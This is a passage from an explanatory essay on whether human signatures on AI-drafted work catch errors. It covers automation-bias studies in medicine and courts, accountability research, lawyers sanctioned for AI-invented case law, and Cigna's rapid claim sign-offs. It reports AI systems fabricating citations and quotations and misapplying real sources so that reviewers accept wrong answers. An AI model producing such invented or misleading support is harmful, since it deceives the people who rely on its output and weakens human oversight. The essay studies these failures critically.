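| 10,000 letters, AI wrong in 1% (hypothetical) | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |
| 736 dermatology answers (calculated from Chanda and colleagues) | 92 | 31 | 67 | 128 |

The questions came from public examination sets, so a model may have been trained on them, which would inflate its score. On open-ended questions that Chanda and colleagues wrote from more recent case reports, CORA scored only 62.2% with a Llama 4 model. The two formats are not directly comparable, but an assistant with that error rate leaves a competent dermatologist many more errors to catch.

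The most worrying result involved the citations. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These groups are small, and the physicians classified the citations themselves, so some may have called a citation supportive because CORA had already persuaded them. Still, the most natural way for a signer to check a draft is to see whether the source contains what the draft attributes to it. That check helps catch invented support, but it is much less useful when the system has misapplied a real source.

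Telling people how reliable the AI is may help them catch its errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, 72 physicians worked through six cases, three with deliberate errors in the AI's recommendation. Those who saw an accuracy rating with each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

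### Better than whom?

In the same trial, doctors with AI can do better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. Two large reviews found this pattern across many fields. One of them, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, and by convention 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Combining the two improved results where the human alone did better than the AI alone, and worsened them where the AI alone did better.

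The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by a medium margin (*g* = 0.53). But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again scored lower, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better on its own.

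The second figure should be interpreted cautiously. It rests on 171 of the 1,955 results, the experiments differed enormously, and the better partner was sometimes the human. Identifying the better partner after seeing the scores also slightly overstates that partner's performance. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. Even so, the two reviews reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

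The right comparison depends on what the institution would do otherwise. The 0.53 would be relevant if the insurer's alternative were a physician writing each letter from scratch. But the insurer already has a system that drafts the letter, and it presents the director's signature as a safeguard. The fair test is therefore whether decisions are better with that safeguard than without it, and the reviews give little reason to expect an improvement where the AI already performs better than the person.

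But this evidence has a gap, because in many experiments the person and the AI look at the same material, so the person can only contribute a second opinion. A reviewer who can get information the AI lacks, as the director could by ringing the ward, is better placed to catch its errors. In an analysis they call exploratory, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the task between them, which hardly happens when a person approves a finished draft.

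### Radiologists who overrode the AI and were usually right

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. Radiologists there used software from Aidoc that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* analysed 32,501 scans from about 17 months between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists knew the software's result when they reported a scan, and disagreed with it in about 2% of cases. Specialist chest radiologists then decided whether the radiologist or the software was right.

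The specialists sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of the disagreements, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) reported an earlier version of the figures from a conference, in which the radiologist was right in 545 of 708 disagreements, or 77%. Review helps if the radiologist is right in more than half of the disagreements, and both shares are far above that. In the conference figures, the radiologists removed 545 errors and added 163.

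Radiologists at Northwell reported clots that the software had missed in 483 patients, accounting for 15% of all confirmed clots. Their 98% agreement with the software therefore does not show that they were rubber-stamping its results. Their override rate of 2.18% was almost identical to the hypothetical director's 2.17%, but barely half of his overrides were right.

The study cannot show how many errors the radiologists failed to catch. The specialists ruled only on disagreements, so if the software and the radiologist missed the same clot, the reading was counted as correct. The published 99.2% sensitivity for radiologists with AI has the same weakness. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, the lead researcher, told the conference that this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy and that the radiologists' knowledge of the AI's result limited what it could measure.

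The 2023 paper *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI system's results for 3,316 patients with the radiologists' reports. Two readers re-examined the evidence to determine who had a clot. By count, the AI was more accurate, missing 23 of 717 clots to the radiologists' 60 and raising two false alarms to their nine. Most of the clots the radiologists missed were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where it is less clear that treatment matters.

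Other software leaves reviewers much more to correct. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a 2026 study, compared an AI tool's findings with radiologists' reports for 650 chest scans and found some difference in 546. The specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two examinations. Relying on one specialist is a weakness, since radiologists may share reporting habits that the software lacks. But it would plainly be a bad idea to remove the radiologist when the tool is this far from the radiologists' standard.

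The same group of reviewers can also accept too many of the AI's errors and reject too much of its correct advice, giving both a low *d* and a high *f*. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 55,000 women in which radiologists tended to agree too often with the AI when it flagged a healthy woman and too rarely when it correctly flagged a suspicious scan. Telling them to trust the AI less, or more, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

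How often people overrule an AI can also change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting lung clots. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking as carefully, and the researchers say the data fit either explanation. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, though it is a crude measure of reading errors. After years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them, so the kind of review a scan received could depend on who was on duty.

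### Judges who were given a risk score

Errors are harder to measure in courts. A radiologist's mistake may show up on a later scan, but a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned to court if released.

Imai and colleagues dealt with this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) by running a randomised trial in Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. Judges saw its recommendations in a random selection of cases and decided the others without them. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have contained about the same proportion of defendants who would have behaved well if released. That proportion is unknown, but subtracting one group's results from the other's cancels it out. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in accuracy even though they could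 not observe all of the judges' mistakes.

They found that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. Their preliminary report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had already found little overall effect on decisions, but some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. A score can therefore change who gets detained without changing average accuracy.

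Judges might have ignored good and bad advice alike, so the result doesn't prove that they caught the tool's errors. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, and finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to them. A second randomised trial, in Utah, may fill some of these gaps. In *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers could see all the information that judges had when they decided, which lets them compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone.

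Judges also face a different task from the director's. A judge receives the score with the case papers and still has to make a decision, whereas the director receives a decision already made and will find it easiest to leave it unchanged.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The insurer example assumed that the detection rate stayed at 40% when the system improved, which favored the director. We should expect people to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, only partly because of carelessness.

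Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of such judgments, explains why. Suppose each draft makes the director suspicious to some degree. Wrong drafts look more suspicious on average, but some correct drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so he has to choose how suspicious he must be before he overrides a draft. If errors are common, a moderately odd draft is quite likely to be wrong, and he should override it. If errors are rare, most odd-looking drafts are correct, and he should wait for stronger grounds.

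The effect can be large. For example, suppose that the suspiciousness of right and wrong drafts follows two normal distributions of equal spread, with wrong drafts averaging two standard deviations higher, and that the director sets his threshold to make as few mistakes as possible overall. He catches about 46% of wrong drafts if 10% of all drafts are wrong, about 23% if 3% are wrong, and about 10% if 1% are wrong. His ability to tell right drafts from wrong ones is the same in each case, but he is correct to require stronger grounds for suspicion when errors are rarer.

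This ideal director would never make matters worse, because his wrongful overrides fall even faster, to about 1 in 2,000 correct drafts when the error rate is 1%. Real reviewers can make matters worse when they keep overriding at the rate that suited an earlier, weaker system. If missed errors do much more harm than wrongful overrides, the director should lower his threshold for overriding and accept more false alarms.

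A second problem is that reviewers may not look closely enough to become suspicious. Suppose the director needs ten minutes to check a file properly, and 1% of drafts are wrong. He will spend nearly 17 hours checking, on average, for each error that reaches him. If he misses an error, he will probably never hear about it, so the checks will keep seeming unnecessary to him. The shorter looking times in the mammography study fit this account, though they show only that readers searched less once the AI had cleared a scan.

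Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to detection at such low rates, because researchers have to include many errors to have enough to count. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and the aneurysm study used false findings in half its scans. Disease is often overrepresented too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied this problem with mammograms from a group in which half the women had cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Radiologists who meet errors or cancers every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, so these experiments may overstate how many rare errors people catch at work. But volunteers may also be less careful than they would be at work, because their mistakes don't hurt anyone, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

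### Loss of skill

How many errors reviewers catch also depends on whether they can do the work unaided, and they may lose that ability when a machine does most of it. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

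All the doctors were experienced, so trainees who never learned the skill can't explain the drop. But the study was observational, and critics suggested that the doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier, not because they had got used to AI. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with and without AI, up from 795. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors might have kept the skill but paid less attention when the usual highlighting was missing. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and later tested both groups unaided, would give a much firmer answer.

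A modest loss could still matter to an institution that relies on review. The fall of about a fifth in the Polish centres is a reasonable size to try out, although finding growths in a bowel is a different task from finding mistakes in a letter, so we can't assume the same figure applies. If the medical director's detection rate fell by a fifth, from 40% to 32%, and everything else in the first example stayed the same, he would correct 96 errors and add 97. The insurer would send 301 wrong letters, one more than if nobody had reviewed them.

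## Does having to sign make people more careful?

The medical director would catch more errors if signing each letter made him read it more closely. Fuller's cautionary function depends on this effect, and so does any institution that presents a signature as a safeguard. Psychologists have tested parts of the idea, mostly on people reporting their own scores for small sums of money. Less controlled evidence comes from lawyers, company executives and engineers, who have worked for decades under rules that allow a careless or dishonest signer to be fined, stripped of a licence or imprisoned.

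### Signing first, and signing with a click

For several years, the best-known finding about signatures was that people report more honestly when they sign at the top of a form rather than the bottom. In 2012, the psychologist Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported an experiment in which 101 people solved puzzles for money and then declared their results on a mock tax form. Those who signed a statement of accuracy before filling in the form were 53% less likely to cheat than those who signed afterwards, according to *When We're Wrong, It's Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*, a later account by members of the team in Scientific American. A second laboratory study and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers had similar results, and several governments tried moving the signature box on their forms.

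Larger tests did not reproduce the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments in which 4,559 people rolled dice or solved anagrams for money. Signing first made no difference to how much they cheated. The five original authors then joined a direct replication of the tax-form experiment. It tested 1,235 people and also found no difference.

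In the field study, customers reported their odometer readings. Kristal and colleagues noticed that the two groups' readings differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone had signed anything. They posted the data, and in 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence from a group of anonymous researchers that the data had been fabricated. The distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, which is what a random number generator would produce. And although thousands of customers had supposedly written their readings by hand, none appeared to have rounded them. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

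These experiments mainly compared places to sign, so they are weak evidence on whether signing itself makes people more honest. Kristal and colleagues thought they had too little evidence to judge whether signing is better than not signing. Two comparisons found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, while an unpublished experiment found that signing first reduced cheating compared with not signing. Field trials of adding an extra signature were no clearer. The extra signature had no effect on taxpayers in Guatemala but reportedly worked with companies selling to the US government.

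The director's click also raises the question of whether the kind of signature matters. Eileen Chou of the University of Virginia ran seven studies on this and concluded in *What's in a name?* (2015) that common electronic signatures fail to curb dishonesty because they give signers little sense of being personally present in the act. In one test, described by the University of Virginia, 312 people timed their own reading, knowing that faster times would earn more. They first signed a promise to report honestly, using different kinds of signature. Those who ticked a box, typed their name or used a computer-generated PIN cheated most. Those who chose a PIN with personal meaning cheated somewhat less, at 69.8%, and 58% of those who signed by hand cheated. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Signing with a stylus worked about as well as signing with a pen.

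These results come from one researcher's studies, in a field where a better-known finding has just been discredited. Most people who signed by hand still cheated. The studies also concern lying about one's own performance, whereas a reviewer is usually tempted to skip a check. The two overlap when a signature means "I checked this", because a director who clicks without reading is then telling a small lie. Chou's studies suggest that a click would do little to make him feel that he is lying.

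### Expecting to explain yourself

A signature might also work by making the signer expect questions. Psychologists call this expectation accountability, and have studied it far more than signatures. Lerner and Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability helps only under particular conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, take an interest in how people reached their judgment, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

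The timing and the audience matter because people can cope with questions without thinking hard. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested three responses to accountability. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its view. People who don't know the audience's view and haven't yet taken a position consider the matter from more sides. Those who have already taken a position mostly look for arguments to defend it.

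A refusal queue meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The director sees the draft's answer before he has formed his own. If his manager tracks how far his end dates depart from the system's predictions, he also knows what his most important audience wants, and can most easily satisfy it by approving the draft. If a patient appeals months later, he will be defending a decision he has already made. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found something similar in a simulated meeting. Advertising agency staff who had to account for their decisions sometimes favoured information that their key constituencies would accept over the most accurate information.

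Whether signing makes people more careful also depends on what they must answer for: how they reached the decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects. One likely reason is that people who follow a defensible method need not fear being blamed for bad luck.

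Patil and colleagues doubt that this carries over to ordinary workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they had to think about it. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can satisfy their employer by following it, even if it is poor. If the insurer's procedure were to open the file, scroll to the end and tick "clinical record reviewed", the director could comply in fifteen seconds.

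### Experiments with unreliable machines

The experiment closest to the director's problem is *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students did a simulated flying task with a computerised aid that monitored the instruments but sometimes missed a problem or recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which aspect they would have to justify. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer of the problems the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. Students who had to answer for their speed or for a separate tracking task did not show the same benefit. An institution that asks for careful review but measures letters per hour may therefore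 be holding its signers accountable for the wrong thing.

The effect was less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar automation failures, and telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or they may simply have been more conscientious, because the researchers found the pattern only after the experiment and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. Pilots also already know that an error could kill them, so a researcher's promise of an interview adds little.

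*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students who used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable removed this difference. Because both aids were wrong often, the test provides little evidence about whether accountability helps people catch rare errors.

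The largest recent test is *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), which reports six experiments on generative AI in office work, with 1,370 participants. In the first, people acted as marketing staff and checked four AI-written social media posts for a clothes shop. Two of the posts contained false statements about opening hours or free shipping. Some participants read that they had to verify the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that basic verification was enough and that nobody would review their work.

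People who felt less accountable reported somewhat more complacency about checking, and more complacent people accepted somewhat more of the false posts. Each one-point drop in felt accountability was associated, through complacency, with about 17% higher odds of accepting the false opening hours. Felt accountability had no significant direct effect on accepting either false post. The analysis also relied on how accountable people said they felt, which weakens the evidence that the instructions themselves caused the difference.

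In one of the later experiments, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complex and participants had several other urgent jobs. In another, complacent people became less willing to check AI output when they worked as part of a team, perhaps because each expected the others to notice mistakes. Adding a second signature could have the same effect, with each signer relying on the other.

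Le and Kunz also found that more complacent people were more willing to use a wrong AI-written letter when the employer judged staff on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results. "Process" in this experiment meant complying with a known company procedure, which is the kind of process accountability that Patil and colleagues expected to fail. That may explain why the result looks like the opposite of the older laboratory findings. For signatures, this probably means that having to explain one's reasoning helps more than having to show that one completed the steps.

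### Lawyers and invented cases

Rule 11, which governs filings in US federal civil cases, defines what a lawyer's signature means. A lawyer who signs and files a document certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that, among other things, its factual claims have evidentiary support or are likely to get it, and its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't require the lawyer to have written the document. A court can punish a breach with a fine or other sanction, and normally holds the law firm responsible too.

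New York's state courts have a similar rule, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it is not frivolous. In June 2026 they added a policy on AI, analysed in Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026). The policy offers judges a model rule requiring anyone who uses AI to "carefully review" the filing and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases or statutes. The signer certifies that this review took place, but Williams points out that the signature doesn't show the review worked. That depends on how often the tool fails and how easily a reader can notice the failures, and lawyers have little evidence about either. Another US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

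In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and it invented cases that supported the claim. Schwartz could not practise in the federal court hearing the claim, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and found that LoDuca had breached Rule 11 by trusting a colleague's work without checking any of it.

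Courts have since seen many more such filings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about parties who relied on material that AI had made up. It held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Williams gives a somewhat higher total of over 2,293. Many of the offenders are people without a lawyer, but Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The trend is similar in Canada but on a smaller scale, with seven decisions flagging fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026 (Law360 Canada, 2026).

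These numbers do not show that lawyers are becoming more careless, because more lawyers now use AI. In surveys that Williams cites, the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and about 40% of organisations used it in 2026. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they presumably catch a larger share. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were free of errors because the signer checked them. But the counts show that a personal duty, professional discipline and three years of embarrassing headlines have not reliably led lawyers to make even the easiest check, which is to look up whether a case exists.

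A law firm's own rules may not make its lawyers careful either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a federal case in Mississippi that Williams discusses, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

The English courts faced the same problem in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a man who needed housing had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court noted that it is unusual for a lawyer to depend on a client for legal research. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators. They found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but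 did not start any, partly because she was very junior.

The *Ayinde* judges also listed the consequences lawyers could face in future, from a public reprimand to a police investigation. They said guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms had to take practical steps to prevent misuse. This put some of the duty on the people who control a signer's training and workload. The problem continued. Five months later, an immigration tribunal dealt with a lawyer who had relied on one invented case and misrepresented four real ones. Charlotin records that the matter ended in a referral to the Bar's regulator.

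Misrepresented cases are harder to catch than invented ones. In a 2026 test that Williams reports, automated citation checkers reliably found nonexistent cases planted in legal briefs, but did not reliably find wrong page references or real cases that did not support the argument. The most sensitive checker found 83% of the errors, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. In the dermatology experiment, physicians had similar trouble with answers that cited a real source. In a study that both Williams and UNC Law Library cite, specialist legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

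Omissions, such as leaving the patient's fall out of the letter, are even harder to catch. Williams argues that a lawyer can find a missing controlling case only by redoing the research. If a rule required the director to certify that everything in the letter was true, he still would not have to check whether anything was missing.

### Executives who certify the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders said they had not known what was in the books. The Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States to sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report, stating that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's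 internal controls and certify that they have evaluated them. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to ten years in prison, and one who does so wilfully risks up to twenty.

Part of the certificate a chief executive signs covers setting up a system for finding errors and testing whether it works. The law doesn't require the executive to check every transaction, which would be impossible in a large company. Many companies responded by having divisional managers sign certificates of their own, so that the chief executive could rely on people closer to the figures. An AI-drafted refusal has no equivalent, because the insurer's software can't sign a certificate that it has read the nursing notes.

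Researchers disagree about whether the signatures changed anything. In the summer of 2002, the US markets regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found that share prices barely responded, whether or not executives certified on time. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that shares in large bank holding companies rose when their chief executives signed. Investors may have learned more from the signatures at banks because banks' accounts are especially hard for outsiders to judge. Neither study measured whether executives read the accounts more carefully before signing.

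Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined company accounts and found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies boosted their reported profits less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also introduced audits of internal controls and a new regulator for auditors, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signatures. It does suggest that people under pressure switch to the methods their certificate covers least. A medical director who feared punishment only for wrongful refusals might likewise overturn many correct draft refusals.

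Proving what a signer knew is also hard. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act's certification rule. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty in a large accounting fraud and testified against him. His lawyers argued that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

### Engineers and consultants

American engineers must meet a stricter standard before signing. A licensed engineer may put a personal seal on plans for a bridge or building only if he or she had "responsible charge" of the work, which broadly means direct control and personal supervision. The rule forbids "plan stamping", in which an engineer sells a seal to somebody who has already finished the drawings. An engineer who takes over another's plans generally has to check and recalculate enough to make the work his or her own, and reading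 through the finished design without finding errors is not enough.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers applied this idea to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer had used an AI drafting tool to produce plans for groundwater works, looked over the results quickly and sealed them. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required. The board faulted the engineer for failing to keep responsible charge of the design, but did not object to the use of AI as such.

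Under a rule like that, the director would have to decide what evidence mattered to the patient's discharge, check that the system had used it, and work through the doubtful points himself, instead of simply approving a finished letter. That would take much of the time the software was meant to save, which is a fair objection to applying the rule to every routine letter. Engineers accept the extra work because the safety of hundreds of people may depend on a single set of plans.

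Even this rule does not guarantee that the engineer checked the work. In 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from their rods, which doubled the load on a critical joint. Several people handled the drawings, but nobody recalculated the load before the engineers' firm approved them. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the senior engineer whose seal was on the structural plans. A state court held that the seal made the senior engineer responsible even though he had left the review to others.

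Management consultants have no comparable rule. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the IT system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. In 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report credited one of his colleagues with a book that did not exist. He then found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model in preparing the report. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, and the department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

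The report carried a famous firm's name, which presumably helped persuade the department to accept it. But no law defined what the firm certified about the footnotes by putting its name on the report, and no individual consultant risked losing a licence. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. A reader who happened to know the literature found them. Deloitte refunded part of its fee, which is a mild penalty for a large firm.

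### When checking is worth the signer's while

Some signers check because they care about getting it right, and no rule is needed to make them. For the others, we can work out roughly how large a penalty would have to be. Let *e* be the error rate, as before, and *d* the detection rate of a proper check. Let *q* be the chance that somebody traces an uncaught error back to the signer, *P* the penalty if they do, and *c* the cost to the signer of a proper check. A signer who thinks only about self-interest will check if

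*e* × *d* × *q* × *P* > *c*

Suppose that 1% of the director's drafts are wrong, a proper check catches 40% of the errors, and one missed error in twenty is traced to him. For checking to be worth his while, the penalty for a traced error has to outweigh the effort of 5,000 checks. At ten minutes a check, that is more than 830 hours, or about five months' work. Few employers would impose such a penalty, and a jury or disciplinary board might hesitate to do so for one bad letter among thousands.

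Suppose that 20% of AI-drafted legal briefs contain an invented case, that looking up the cases finds 95% of them, and that the judge or the other side exposes half of those that get through. A penalty only about eleven times as burdensome as the check would then make checking worthwhile. If looking up the citations takes half an hour, losing six hours' work would be enough, and even the fine in *Mata* was worth more than that. Skipping the check is therefore probably a bad gamble for the lawyers who still file invented cases. Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, and heavier fines would do little to change the behaviour of lawyers who don't know they need to check. Others may think they won't be caught, or be too rushed to consider the risk.

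Judging by the professions, signing seems to make people most careful when they have a defined duty, a real chance to perform it, and someone likely to notice if they don't. A lawyer who must confirm that every cited case exists can do so in an afternoon, and faces an opponent paid to find mistakes. These conditions are about as favourable as they get, and some lawyers still fail. The director's position is worse on every count. The insurer may never have told him what his click certifies, and he has only seconds for each letter. The patient is the person most likely to object, but she may not know that the system overlooked the nurse's note.

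## What does a clinician's signature stand for in healthcare?

American clinicians now approve AI-assisted notes, refusals of insurance cover and prescription renewals. They differ greatly in what they see before they sign and how long they look at it. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note can check it against her own memory of the patient, while an insurer's medical director, who may not even open the file, has no other source of information about the patient.

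### Notes the doctor didn't write

A doctor who uses an AI scribe reads the draft note, corrects it and signs it. The note then joins the patient's record, where the next doctor will look for the diagnosis and an insurer may look for grounds to pay or refuse a claim. By signing, the doctor vouches that the note accurately describes the visit. Readers may assume she wrote it, although she can now honestly claim only to have checked it.

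Doctors in a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, seem to have done some checking. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* describes a trial in which 238 physicians used Microsoft DAX, used Nabla or worked as usual for two months from November 2024, covering 72,000 patient visits. Physicians with Nabla cut their average writing time from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds a note. The saving with DAX was not statistically significant. Physicians using either scribe scored about 7% better on burnout than the control group, though the researchers want larger studies to confirm this.

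Nearly four minutes a note is a long time for someone who only clicks "sign". But the average doesn't separate reading from typing, and it could hide some doctors who signed at once. The physicians said that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and they reported one mild safety event. They could only report the errors they noticed. (UCLA's press release was itself drafted with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the study's authors and the communications staff reviewed and edited it.)

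Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, reports that 94.7% of the notes in a 2024 pilot at UC Davis Health were free of serious errors. The mistakes included a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, an instruction to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed, and a wrong dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and signed nearly 15% of notes without any edits.

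These figures don't measure how many serious errors remained after doctors signed the notes. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 0.8% of all notes (15% of 5.3%) had a serious error and no edits. Doctors may well have left the good drafts alone, which would make that share smaller. But a doctor who corrects a pronoun can still miss the aspirin error, so some edited notes probably kept serious errors too.

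At that error rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get a draft with a serious error about once a day, often enough to remind her that the drafts need reading. She also remembers whether she prescribed aspirin, but her memory helps much less if she signs the whole day's notes at ten in the evening. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, in guidance that Bala quotes, makes no allowance for this and holds that responsibility for a note's accuracy "remains with the clinician".

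Memory is also less useful when the doctor has to work out what to say next. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages, based on 146,000 conversations. A 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug had written that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft said the medication might take some adjustment in diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. The physician had to think about the patient again from the beginning, because checking each sentence of the draft against her record might have turned up nothing wrong.

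Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote the study, says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but that a physician who has to change three-quarters of a draft may spend longer on it than writing from scratch. A busy doctor therefore has a reason to leave a mediocre draft unedited.

### Cigna's batches

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. PxDx, which is simpler than an AI scribe, checks whether Cigna's policies cover the procedure for the diagnosis code on the claim, and sends mismatches to a medical director for sign-off. According to the Becker's article *Lawsuits pile up against Cigna over alleged mass claim denials*, ProPublica found that Cigna's physicians refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022,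 taking an average of 1.2 seconds over each.

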